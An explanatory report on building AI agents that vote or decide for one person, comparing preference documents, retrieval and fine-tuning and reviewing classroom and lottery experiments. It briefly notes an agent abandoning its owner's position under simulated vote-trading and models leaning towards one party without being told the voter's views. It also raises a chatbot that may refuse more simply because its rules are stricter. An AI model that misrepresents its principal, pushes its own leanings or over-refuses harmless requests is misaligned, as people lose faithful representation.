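# Representing one person's preferences for an AI agent: prompt documents, retrieval and fine-tuning

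## What does it mean for an AI agent to represent one person's preferences?

An AI agent represents a person when it makes decisions that are that person's to make, such as votes, purchases or offers in a negotiation, and aims to decide as the person would. Such agents usually run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions and follow instructions. These models contain a lot of general information about subjects such as takeovers and school bonds, but none about the person the agent represents. Someone has to provide that information, and how they do so influences which of the person's wishes affect the agent's decisions.

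Suppose a shareholder has forty ballot items to vote on and no time to read them. Most are director elections and pay packages, a few are requests for a company to report on its emissions or political donations, and one is a proposed takeover. According to Levine (2026), in *The AI Will Vote the Shares*, anyone with a diversified portfolio of US stocks faces hundreds of such questions a year, and almost none of them matters economically to the person answering. An agent will process all forty items and vote for her, but she has told it only a few things about herself and nothing about these items.

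### Where people propose to use such agents

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for giving each investor an AI agent. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote with little idea of what the investors want. Some large managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets investors choose among several ready-made voting policies. But an investor has to accept every position in the chosen policy, and only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. An assembly of about 150 randomly selected shareholders could deliberate carefully, but it would leave everyone else out. An agent for each investor would be cheap and could follow exceptions that no ready-made policy contains. For example, an investor might back climate proposals except in the industry where they work. The investor would receive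 a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct the agent.

Fulay and colleagues also describe several risks. Predictions may be worse for some groups of people than for others, the law is unclear about who is responsible for a vote that misstates the investor's wishes, and investors may stop paying attention. They respond to the last concern by arguing that most retail investors hardly vote now, so an agent could only add to their influence. This is reasonable for shareholders but weaker for public elections, where far more people already take part. The paper offers an argument and a research agenda, but no test of its own.

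Voters on ballot measures have much the same trouble as the shareholder. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* reports that California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions and that the official guide ran to 128 pages. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that learns a voter's views from past votes and conversations, acts alone when those views settle the question, and otherwise asks the voter. The article treats proxies that advise voters as a nearer prospect and proxies that actually vote as far more speculative. It also raises the objection that people form political preferences partly by arguing with one another, so even a perfectly accurate proxy may leave its owner with fewer convictions to represent if it takes over the arguing.

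DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on spending and rules, are a third setting. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a voting "delegate agent" for the first quarter of 2026. The agent would at first vote according to a general evaluation of each proposal, and versions personalised to a member would come later, so the initial delegate would represent a set of criteria rather than a particular person.

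### Prompt, weights and three representations

A language model computes output text from input text. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, write this as Y = M(X; θ), where M is the model, X the input, Y the output and θ the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The input, called the prompt, contains instructions, the proposal and whatever the builder includes about the person. It has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can process at once. When the shareholder's agent moves from item 12 to item 13, nothing about her carries over unless the software puts it in the prompt again or someone has changed the weights.

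A model's context window is often large enough to hold the source material about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in the prompt. A decade of someone's email, however, can be too long to fit.

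Let x be a proposal and f(x) the decision of the base model, which is the model before anyone adds information about the person. There are three ways to add this information.

- A preference document d is a text about her values, rules or past choices. The agent computes f(x | d), with the same d for every x.
- Retrieval starts from a record H, the raw store of her answers, votes and writings. For each proposal, software selects the k items of H most relevant to x, and the agent computes f(x | the k items of H most relevant to x). The text about her therefore changes from one ballot item to the next.
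- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of decisions and so changes the weights. The agent computes f′(x), and the prompt need not mention her at all. The usual method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Fulay and colleagues describe the difference between prompting and fine-tuning in terms of how their agent estimates the probability that a given investor would approve a given proposal. Prompting uses the same function for every investor and varies only the information about each one, whereas fine-tuning changes the function. A probability is also more useful to the investor than a yes or no, because an agent that estimates a 0.52 probability that she would approve has good reason to ask her.

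Builders can combine the methods. They can put a short document in every prompt alongside a few retrieved items, or give a document to a fine-tuned model, which gives f′(x | d). Park and colleagues took the second approach. They trained extra weights on some participants' answers, then tested the model on other participants, whose interviews and survey responses they put in the prompt. Training on many people can improve how a model gets from a record to an answer, but only a model trained on one person's own data could do without that person's record.

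Suppose now that the shareholder once wrote, "I oppose takeovers unless workers keep their jobs."

If that sentence is in a prompt document, it goes into the prompt forty times but is relevant only once. When the takeover comes up, the model has her exact words, including the condition, alongside the terms of the deal. It must still judge whether a two-year guarantee for head-office staff counts as workers keeping their jobs. She can also open the document, find the sentence and change it.

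Under retrieval, the sentence is one of hundreds in H. It will probably rank near the top for an item headed "Approve the takeover". But if the ballot instead asks her to approve an issue of new shares under an agreement dated 3 March, and only the attached papers explain the takeover, the sentence may not be among the k items retrieved. The agent would then vote as though she had never written it, and a reader might not be able to tell this from its stated reasons.

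Fine-tuning typically requires someone to turn the sentence into examples that pair proposals with her decisions. If the examples include takeovers with job guarantees that she backed and takeovers without them that she opposed, the model can learn the condition. If she has only ever voted on takeovers that cut jobs, her votes fit "opposes all takeovers" just as well, so the model can't learn the "unless" from them. Nobody can check for the condition by reading the model's weights. Fulay and colleagues raise the broader worry that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals may do badly on everything else.

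### Choices, preferences, values and strength

Her sentence is already a generalisation, and "preference" tends to cover several different things. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, define a user's preferences as "specific likes, dislikes, interests, and priorities". It helps to distinguish four notions when an agent has to decide on new proposals.

A choice is a single recorded act, such as a shareholder's vote last May against a merger of two companies. A preference ranks options and holds beyond one occasion. For example, she would rather have no takeover than one that eliminates jobs. A value explains several preferences at once. If she believes that employees should not lose out so that owners can gain, that belief explains her view of takeovers and gives the agent a basis for representing her in votes on plant closures or pensions. The strength of a preference is how much she would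 give up to satisfy it. She might drop her objection to a takeover if the buyer offered 40% above the market price, or she might not drop it at any price.

An agent may have to infer a person's values from their choices, or their choices from their values, and either inference can fail. A vote against a merger could equally reflect concern for workers, distrust of the buyer or a low offer, so a record of votes alone doesn't show which value was behind them. A stated value, in turn, may not settle a particular case. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which students built agents to vote on their behalf. One student asked his agent what it had assumed about him, and the answer included a principle he had never stated but recognised as his own view, that companies should be transparent but not constrained. In a simulated legislature where agents could trade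 votes, another student's agent abandoned her position on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had not given it enough to defend that position under pressure.

An agent casting a single yes-or-no vote for someone may never need to know how strong that person's preferences are, but it can hardly negotiate for them without knowing, because every concession depends on what matters more to them.

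### How to measure whether an agent represents someone

A fair test uses held-out proposals, on which the tester knows the person's decision but has kept it out of everything that went into the agent. The test must also exclude proposals that nearly repeat something the agent was given. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They compared 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that the interview had in effect already asked.

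The *match rate* is the share of held-out decisions on which the agent makes the same choice as the person. If the shareholder later works through all forty items herself and the agent agrees with her on thirty, the match rate is 0.75. This number is hard to interpret on its own, and four other measures help.

The *no-person baseline* is the match rate of f(x), the same base model told nothing about her. It can be well above chance when most people vote the same way on most items, as they may in routine director elections. It also reflects the model's own leanings. Ervine (2026) describes a test in which language models recommended shareholder votes without a voting policy to follow. Claude's recommendations often depended on the experience of the challengers' nominees, while Gemini's gave more weight to management's wish to avoid disruption, and the same model sometimes gave different answers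 to the same question. A shareholder whose opinions resemble one model's leanings would get a high match rate from that model before telling it anything.

The *demographics-only baseline* is the match rate when the prompt contains only facts such as age, sex, race, region or party. An agent that cannot beat it has captured little about the person beyond what she shares with people like her. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a simpler, related baseline for policy choices in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a "bundle rule" that assumes a left-wing or right-wing citizen always picks the proposals of the candidate on the same side.

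*Retest agreement* is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again later. People change their answers more often than one might expect, and it is unfair to penalise an agent for missing an answer that the person would not have repeated. *Normalised accuracy* allows for this by dividing the agent's match rate by the person's retest agreement on the same questions.

A high normalised accuracy can come mostly from the base model. Suppose the shareholder's agent has a match rate of 0.68 and her own retest agreement is 0.80, so the agent's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. If the no-person baseline is 0.65, the base model already has a normalised accuracy of 0.81 without any information about her. On forty ballot items, everything she told the agent adds about one correct vote (27.2 against 26). This closes a fifth of the gap between the baseline and her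 own consistency, since (0.68 − 0.65) / (0.80 − 0.65) = 0.2. If the baseline were 0.50, the same match rate would close 60% of the gap.

Published figures need the same care. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% often quoted from earlier results by Park and colleagues is normalised, and that agents given only demographics reached about 70% on the same scale. The current version of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, gives raw match rates on the survey. Always picking the sample's most common answer scores 59.3%, while agents score 60.4% with demographics and 72.8% with interviews plus other survey answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, their answers matched their original ones 79.5% of the time. Dividing by that retest figure raises the demographic result to 76%, which looks good even though the raw score is only 1.1 percentage points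 higher than that of a rule that ignores individual differences.

Park and colleagues also tested more directly whether their simulations answered like the person being simulated. For 200 participants, simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, agreement with the uninformed simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

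Retest agreement is a benchmark that an agent can exceed. Suppose the shareholder gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 89% of the time and the other answer 11% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions will agree on about 80% of questions (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). An agent that always gives her usual answer will match 89% of her answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11. A score of 1 therefore does not mean that an agent has captured everything stable about a person.

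The match rate also gives every item the same weight. If the takeover is the only one of the forty she cares about, an agent can score 39 out of 40 and still fail her. The match rate also treats her actual decision as the right answer, while Fulay and colleagues hope that agents will eventually vote as an investor would with more time and knowledge. An agent that voted differently from her because of a clause she had overlooked would lose a point. To test for that kind of representation, the tester would have to give her time to study the proposals before recording her decisions.

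## How well did preference documents work when students tested them on real votes?

In 2026, thirty Stanford undergraduates in a business school class tested preference documents against their own votes on shareholder proposals. Andrew Hall, a political economist who heads Free Systems, a lab that studies AI and politics, ran the class with Madeleine Mayhew and Piper Fleming. Fulay and colleagues had proposed a similar test the year before, in which researchers would collect people's votes on existing shareholder proposals and check whether an agent could predict them. The class's test was small and informal, but the students wrote their own preference documents and included much more than lists of answers.

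### How the class ran the test

The week before the session, each student voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals in a survey. The teachers said only that they were collecting preferences. This was a sensible precaution, because students who knew about the test might have voted in ways an agent could easily predict.

In class, each student talked to Claude about how they wanted to vote. Fleming's software stored the responses in a file called preferences.json and inserted the file verbatim into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, which returned a vote and its reasons in a fixed format that the software could score. Nobody changed the model's weights, so the agents differed only in their documents. The students didn't need to know how to code. According to Free Systems'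 *An army of citizens building evals*, Fleming had prepared the structure so they could concentrate on the governance questions.

### Five ways to write the document

By default, Claude interviewed students about how they would vote on specific proposals, and Hall expected short answers. A document made of those answers would have given the agent a student's positions on perhaps twenty proposals, but the agent would have had to infer the reasons for them and how far they applied to other proposals. Many students did something more elaborate, and Free Systems describes five approaches. The post doesn't reproduce any of the files, so readers can only infer from the conversations what the prompts contained.

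One student began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered questions one at a time. After about twenty, she noticed that Claude kept returning to environmental and diversity issues that her paragraph already covered. She asked for ten rapid questions that it thought she would find hard and controversial, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Her document probably still consisted largely of answers, but they now included subjects on which her earlier answers gave little guidance. Information theory offers a rough measure of the gain. If an agent is already 95% sure that she will say yes, her answer provides 0.29 bits of information on average. If it considers yes and no equally likely, her answer provides a full bit, more than three times as much. Claude presumably didn't calculate this, and had to guess what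 she would find hard from the little she had already told it.

Another student answered only a handful of questions before asking Claude to interview him about his broader values and challenge his replies, to see whether he could defend them. Claude periodically summarised what it had learned, and he responded to the summary. A debate like this can record which objections a person has considered and rejected, and which ones led them to add a condition. For example, if Claude interviewed the shareholder who opposes takeovers unless workers keep their jobs, it might ask about a company that will go bankrupt without a buyer. An agent could learn from her reply what her past votes would show only if she had voted on such a case.

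A more legalistic student answered only five questions, but at length. Each answer gave his decision, the framework behind it, the evidence the agent should consult, the exceptions, and the cases the framework did not cover. His rules on emissions, for example, also covered pollution and deforestation but excluded ESG (environmental, social and governance) proposals, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. Most investors would count emissions as an ESG issue, so a model would be unlikely to guess this boundary from his votes. Hall and his colleagues describe the approach as a bet that the agent would do well on proposals that fitted one of his categories and badly on everything else, but they give no score for it.

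A fourth approach was to have the agent explain itself. A student let Claude choose ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters they had not discussed. This conversation produced the unstated principle about companies being transparent but not constrained. The student could accept or reject that generalisation before it affected any vote, whereas an agent with only a list of answers must generalise afresh each time it votes, without its owner seeing the result beforehand. He also learned that Claude's questions had clustered on a few topics, which made its assumptions narrow.

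The last student skipped the questions. She had Claude read the Substack newsletters she follows and use them to write a "constitution" of several paragraphs, similar to the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. This takes little time and can give an agent principles on subjects nobody thought to ask about, but the principles are other people's. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* took a similar approach to California's June 2026 primary, giving Claude a general outlook and the names of three favourite political writers. For the schools superintendent race, Claude worked out what one of them, Kelsey Piper, would want, including phonics-based reading lessons, standardised tests and openness to charter schools, and described the best candidate by that standard. A reading list would not reveal that someone enjoys Piper's writing but disagrees with her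 about charter schools.

### What a 62% match rate means

On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. Free Systems calls this "hardly impressive" compared with the 50% expected from random voting, but it does seem to be better than chance. If thirty agents each cast ten independent votes by flipping coins, their average would fall between about 44% and 56% in 95 out of 100 such tests.

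A more useful comparison than a coin flip would be Haiku 4.5 with an empty file, but the class reported no such baseline. If 62% of the students voted with the majority on each proposal, an agent that always voted with the majority would match 62% of the votes without any information about individual students. Undergraduates who choose the same class may well agree more often than that, in which case the agents did worse than this simple rule.

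The base model's own leanings can also strongly affect the baseline. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races, without describing the voter. When the prompt demanded one name, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. Shareholder proposals are not party contests, and the consumer versions of both products initially declined to answer the same question. Still, some of the class's 62% could come from the model's leanings happening to match the students'.

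Fleming could run a fairly good check with data the class already has by scoring each agent against the other students' votes as well as its owner's. If agents matched their owners' votes 62% of the time and other students' votes 60% of the time, the personal content of the documents would have added about two percentage points. A baseline without any person's preferences would need only ten more queries, one for each proposal.

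Measuring how consistent the students were would require asking them to vote again. If they were about as consistent as the participants in the study by Park and colleagues (79.5%), a 62% match rate would be a normalised accuracy of 0.78. This is less impressive than it sounds, because flipping a coin would score 0.63 on the same scale.

The students also voted before they talked to Claude, while the stated aim was an agent that votes as its owner would after reading each proposal carefully. If a conversation changed a student's mind, the agent would learn the new view and be marked wrong for not matching the old vote. This may have happened, since Hall and his colleagues admit that they were unsure what they thought on many issues, and that it sometimes felt as though Claude was doing the thinking for them.

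Hall had previously got much higher agreement from a prompt document when the voter was an institution. In the project where he built his own delegate, Free Systems also put the voting principles of ISS, a large firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, into a prompt for the model Claude Sonnet 4. With the right wording, the agent agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Part of the difference is probably that ISS follows guidelines, so a document can capture much of what determines its votes, while a student has no such guidelines until somebody helps her write them. But the two figures are not strictly comparable. Hall seems to have tried several prompts on the same 35 proposals, and small changes in wording noticeably affected the agreement rate, so the 90% may be partly the result of fitting the prompt to those votes.

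### The two perfect scores

Two agents each matched all ten of their student's votes. One belonged to the student who had asked for hard questions and the other to the student who had asked for a debate. Free Systems puts the chance of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had voted by coin flip. It concludes that hard questions and debate are probably a good way to train such agents, but acknowledges that the tests need to be repeated.

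The calculation is easy to check. Let q be the probability that a single agent gets all ten votes right, and n the number of agents. The probability that at least two of them do so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

An agent guessing by coin flip would get all ten votes right with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all thirty agents guessed this way, the chance that at least two would get every vote right is about 1 in 2,450. The published figure fits 22 agents, so perhaps eight went unscored, but the post doesn't give the number scored.

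Either way, coin-flipping is the wrong assumption, because the agents were right 62% of the time on average. If every agent independently had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, its chance of a perfect score, q, would be 0.62¹⁰ = 0.0084. Two or more perfect scores would then occur about 1.5% of the time with 22 agents and 2.6% of the time with 30, roughly 65 times as often as if the agents had flipped coins.

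That is still unlikely enough to suggest that some agents were better than others, or that an agent's ten votes were not independent. Ordinary differences between agents would be enough to explain it. If ten of the thirty agents had an 80% chance of getting each vote right and the other twenty had a 53% chance, the average would still be 62%, but two or more agents would get perfect scores about three times in ten.

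Such variation could come from how students built their documents or from differences between the students. Someone who supports nearly every proposal, or whose opinions resemble the base model's, is easy to represent. A student with clear, settled views may also be more likely to ask for hard questions or enjoy a debate, and might have scored just as well with a plain list of answers.

The two successful students also used different methods. One answered about thirty questions to cover more topics, while the other answered very few and spent his time defending his views. The post does not report how many other students asked for hard questions or started debates, or how their agents did. The owners of any two top agents would probably have done something distinctive that looked like an explanation afterwards.

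Ten votes are also too few to judge one agent's accuracy reliably. An agent with a true match rate of 74% would match all ten about 5% of the time. The ideal agent in the earlier example, which always gives the shareholder's usual answer and so matches 89% of her votes, would match all ten only 31% of the time.

### What a comparison of methods would need

To learn which method works, the teachers would have needed to assign methods to students at random and include many more students. Detecting a difference between match rates of 62% and 72%, with the conventional 80% chance of success, takes about 340 independent votes per method. At ten votes per student, that is 34 students per method, more than the whole class.

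The most important missing comparison is with agents built from an ordinary questionnaire. The class reported no scores for such agents, so it could not show that the conversations did any better than a fixed set of questions. Hall and his colleagues conclude that AI can learn people's preferences in ways that traditional surveys cannot, because an interviewer can adapt its questions and ask about reasons. This is plausible, and Fulay and colleagues also recommend open-ended questions to capture the reasoning behind a shareholder's views. The class also had no fine-tuned agents or agents with retrieval, though retrieval would probably have made little difference because each student's whole file fitted in the prompt.

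A better test would also run each agent more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. One reader of the Free Systems post suggested taking five responses and using the best or the median. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) shows how to separate this variation from the effect of personal information. 160 US ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Even two answers without memory differed somewhat in partisan slant, but the gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Asking each question only once in each setting would have mixed this small effect with ordinary variation. The class could have used the same design with full and empty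 preference files.

Some of these gaps result from how Hall chooses to work. His lab publishes new research every week, and he told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that AI companies change their products too quickly for slow studies alone to keep up. He wants faster research that meets "some minimal standards of rigor" alongside longer studies. By that standard the class did its job, because the students suggested methods worth testing that Hall and his colleagues had not expected.

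The lab's later posts on the class report no second run of the vote test. The students moved on to a simulated legislature and then built their own evaluations of AI models. One of the fifteen final projects in Free Systems' *Teaching the New Loop* compares two ways of writing a document. Two students wrote constitutions for a child's chatbot, based on either a parent's multiple-choice answers or a guided conversation. The conversation-based versions refused all 24 adversarial prompts that the multiple-choice versions had failed to handle. This is mildly encouraging for conversation, but a chatbot can refuse more because its instructions are stricter. The project summary doesn't include how often either version refused harmless requests, and refusing bad requests is different from predicting a parent's decisions.

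A much larger experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), did include a comparison condition. Its 746 participants helped allocate an AI safety budget in three ways: they joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent represent them in a discussion among agents, and gave their input to a single AI system that reasoned alone. They preferred taking part directly to having an agent, and having an agent to using the single system. But these are opinions about the process, and people may like being represented by an agent that would have chosen differently from them.

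It is also unclear how much effort people will put into a preference document. Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time shareholders spend teaching an agent and how accurately it represents them. Replying to a reader, Hall noted that his students were naturally inclined to find the exercise useful and interesting. He now wants to test whether members of the general public are willing to train an agent and then retrain it regularly.

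## Do people convey their preferences better in written instructions or through past choices?

A preference document can contain a person's own account of what she wants, a list of things she has chosen, or both. Economists call what she says she wants her stated preferences, and what her choices imply she wants her revealed preferences. Most of the Stanford students' documents mixed the two, so their votes could not show which was more useful. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared them in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using the same people, model and test.

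### How the experiment worked

The participants were US adults recruited online. Each first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where a lottery is a set of money prizes with known probabilities. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Later they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs. The September 2026 version of the paper analyses data from 267 people.

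Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The choice agent's prompt contained the person's first 13 choices, and the instruction agent's prompt contained what the person had written. Both agents then predicted the 13 new choices.

Participants had a reason to write their instructions carefully, because an agent's pick could determine their bonus. They didn't know that their second set of choices would be the benchmark, so they had no reason to stick to those instructions just to be consistent.

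In each set, two of the 13 pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly better. Five were hard, with similar average payouts and no obvious shortcut. The other six tested for well-known ways people depart from the standard economic theory of risk.

### One pair of lotteries

The six test questions follow a formula, which is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the prizes are $10 and $14. One question offers

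- A: $10 for certain, or
- B: an 80% chance of $14.

A related question cuts both chances to a quarter of what they were:

- C: a 25% chance of $10, or
- D: a 20% chance of $14.

B pays $11.20 on average, 12% more than A, and D pays $2.80 on average, 12% more than C.

Someone might write, "I like to play it safe, but I'll take a chance if the payoff is worth it." This doesn't settle either question. "Play it safe" favours A, but the agent has to guess whether an extra $1.20 on average is "worth it", and neither C nor D is safe. A more precise instruction would lead the agent to choose A and then D: "Take guaranteed money unless the gamble pays at least 20% more on average. If nothing is guaranteed, take the higher average."

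Choosing A and then D is common, and it contradicts expected utility theory. The theory assumes that a person attaches a value u to each amount of money and picks the lottery with the highest average value. Setting u(0) = 0, she prefers A to B if

u(10) > 0.8 × u(14),

and she prefers C to D if

0.25 × u(10) > 0.2 × u(14).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first, so anyone who follows the theory and picks A must also pick C. Economists call the switch from A to D the common ratio effect.

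Past choices can instead be used to estimate how cautious she is. Suppose she values a payout x at u(x) = x^(1−γ), where γ measures caution. At γ = 0 she cares only about the average payout, and a higher γ means she gives up more money to avoid risk. Choosing A over B then implies that γ is above about 0.34. Each further choice narrows the range or shows that she is inconsistent. Ellis and Huang fitted a model of this type to each person's first 13 choices, allowing for errors, and used it as a benchmark for the choice agent.

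The new questions also changed option A slightly, from a certain payment to a 95% chance of one. Read literally, the precise instruction about guaranteed money no longer applies, so the agent must decide whether the person who wrote it would treat 95% as good enough. An agent faces the same difficulty in deciding whether a two-year guarantee for head-office staff meets the shareholder's condition about jobs.

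### How much the information about the person added

The choice agent did better than the instruction agent, by three percentage points. Ellis and Huang report these average match rates on the new questions:

| Information about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
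| Expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Claude matched 74% of choices when it had the person's past choices and 71% when it had their written instructions. This difference is statistically clear but small, at about 0.4 of a correct prediction over 13 questions. The baseline is more important for judging the result, because Claude matched 65% of choices without knowing anything about the person. Written instructions added six points to that, or about 0.8 correct predictions out of 13, and past choices added nine points, or about 1.2.

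These gains are modest partly because the easy questions left little room for improvement. The choice agent matched 99% of them and the instruction agent 95%. If the uninformed agent also matched nearly all of them, it matched about 59% on the other 11 questions, compared with 66% for the instruction agent and 70% for the choice agent.

The gains should also be judged against how consistently people answer, but the experiment did not ask anyone the same 13 questions twice. If people matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time, about what Park and colleagues found, the instructions would close 40% of the gap between the baseline and that 80%, and the choices would close 60%. The fitted model's 75% suggests that the choices may not have contained much more usable information. Its predictions agreed with the choice agent's 80% of the time, so Claude seems to have used the choices about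 as well as a standard economic model does.

When the agent saw only two of a person's hard choices, or two of the six designed to test the theory, its average match rate was about the same as that of the agent given written instructions. Two easy choices raised the rate only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers those the same way. More choices helped, but each added less than the one before. This supports the student's approach of asking Claude for questions it thought she would find hard, but these questions took economists to design, and nobody has a comparable set for shareholder proposals.

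### Why people's own instructions did worse

Either people left useful information out of their instructions, or Claude failed to use the information they included. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices, along with the information and directions the person had seen, and had it write the instructions instead. An agent given these instructions matched 73% of the new choices, significantly better than the 71% from people's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from the 74% from the raw choices.

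So a written document can contain nearly all the useful information in 13 choices, but people's own documents usually didn't. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the AI did, while the AI used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. Someone who writes "go for the highest chance" has described a feature she notices, but not how much money she would give up for it. The agent needs to know that amount when the lottery with the better chance pays less.

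It is less clear why people left this out. They may know how they weigh chance against money but not think to write it down, in which case a better form or an interviewer would help. Or they may not know, because they decide case by case and have no rule to report. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it rules out forgetting, because participants could look at their choices while writing.

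Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is weaker. They measured how similar in meaning each person's instructions were to the AI's version. Greater similarity was associated with more agreement between the two sets of predictions, but it explained only about 2% of the variation. Similarity was not significantly associated with a smaller gap between the choice agent and the instruction agent at the 5% level.

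Having an AI write the document doesn't guarantee quality either. When the analysis was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote scored only 71%, no better than the ones people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 74% when it used Claude's instructions, so its lower score came from how it wrote instructions rather than how it read them. Thirteen choices between lotteries are also easier to summarise than years of votes and emails.

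### Did some people do better with instructions?

The choice agent beat the instruction agent for 46% of people, did worse for 28% and tied for 27%. This kind of split would arise even if everyone were alike, so we can't conclude from it that about a quarter of people are better at explaining what they want than at showing it through their choices.

The two agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, or about three out of 13 for each person. Every question had two options, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. The choice agent's average was three points higher, so it must have been right in about 56% of disagreements. If that rate were the same for everyone, chance alone would put the choice agent ahead for about 47% of people, behind for 31% and level for 22%. The actual figures are close to these, so a person's result on 13 questions shows very little about which method suits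 her.

Comparing groups of people gives better evidence. Ellis and Huang counted how many times, from zero to four, each person's first choices showed the common ratio effect or a similar departure from expected utility theory. Among people who showed none, both agents had match rates of 77% to 78%. With each additional departure, the match rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for the instruction agent and 2.6 points lower for the choice agent. These estimates imply match rates of about 61% for the instruction agent and 68% for the choice agent among people who showed all four.

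One possible reason is that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory only has to describe how much she values different amounts of money, but they must also describe how they treat probabilities, such as giving extra weight to certainty. Their choices reflect both without their having to separate them. The instruction agent also did relatively better for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, who may have put more effort into their instructions.

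Participants were poor judges of which agent to use. Before the second set of questions, each had to pick one of the agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Always picking the choice agent would have been right 62% of the time. Most people did pick an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, so the problem was their beliefs about the agents. Those who picked the instruction agent thought on average that it was more accurate, when it was actually less accurate. Those who picked the choice agent were right on average that it was more accurate, but greatly overestimated its advantage.

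This result somewhat understates how well participants could judge the agents, because which agent counted as "more accurate" depended on about three questions per participant. Even someone who understood both agents perfectly would often have been marked wrong. Still, the result suggests that a company building voting agents should not simply ask its customers which method represents them better.

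### When instructions and past choices conflict

A builder could put both written instructions and past choices in the prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 147 participants, the agent given both did significantly worse than the agent given choices alone, and only marginally better than the agent given instructions alone. In principle it should have done at least as well as either, since a model can ignore the less reliable source.

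The reason is that Claude tended to follow the written instructions when the two sources conflicted. In the September version, a Claude agent given both sources sided with the instructions in 67% of the cases where the choice agent and the instruction agent predicted different answers, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. If Claude leaned towards the instructions regardless of which source was right, it would get about 48% of the conflicts right and match about 72% of all choices, two percentage points fewer than with the choices alone.

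Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from training. Anthropic trains Claude with a method built around written principles, which they think gives priority to a user's stated goals, whereas OpenAI relies on human ratings of answers. This is a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways and the experiment did not vary the training. It matters more to a builder that the same prompt can give a person's instructions different weight in different models, without the person or the builder choosing this.

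However, following the instructions may not be a mistake. The experiment counts the person's next choice as correct, which is reasonable for small lotteries, but people often write instructions because they want to change what they do. Suppose the shareholder voted with management for ten years because she never read the proposals, and now writes, "Support every request for emissions reporting." An agent that relied on her record would vote with management again. She might vote the same way if she were hurried, but the agent would still have disobeyed her. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ because of impatience or a wish to look good, it may be unclear which are the person's true preferences.

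An agent can at least use conflicts to decide when to ask. When the two agents in the experiment agreed, they were right about 80% of the time, and when they disagreed, neither was much better than a coin flip. An agent that asked its owner whenever they disagreed would refer about three in 13 questions to her and match about 85% of her choices overall, if she answered as she would have chosen. It would also learn whether her instruction was a new policy or a poor description of her old one.

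### How far lotteries tell us about values

Lotteries are an unusually favourable case for past choices. Every option consists of amounts and probabilities, so each choice is informative about the others. Ellis and Huang also designed the new set of questions to be structurally similar to the old one. A shareholder's votes in thirty director elections would be much less informative about how she would vote on a takeover, while one sentence from her about jobs would apply directly. Ellis and Huang's results show that past choices are slightly better than instructions when the new decisions are similar to the old ones. The results don't cover different kinds of decisions, where written principles should have an advantage.

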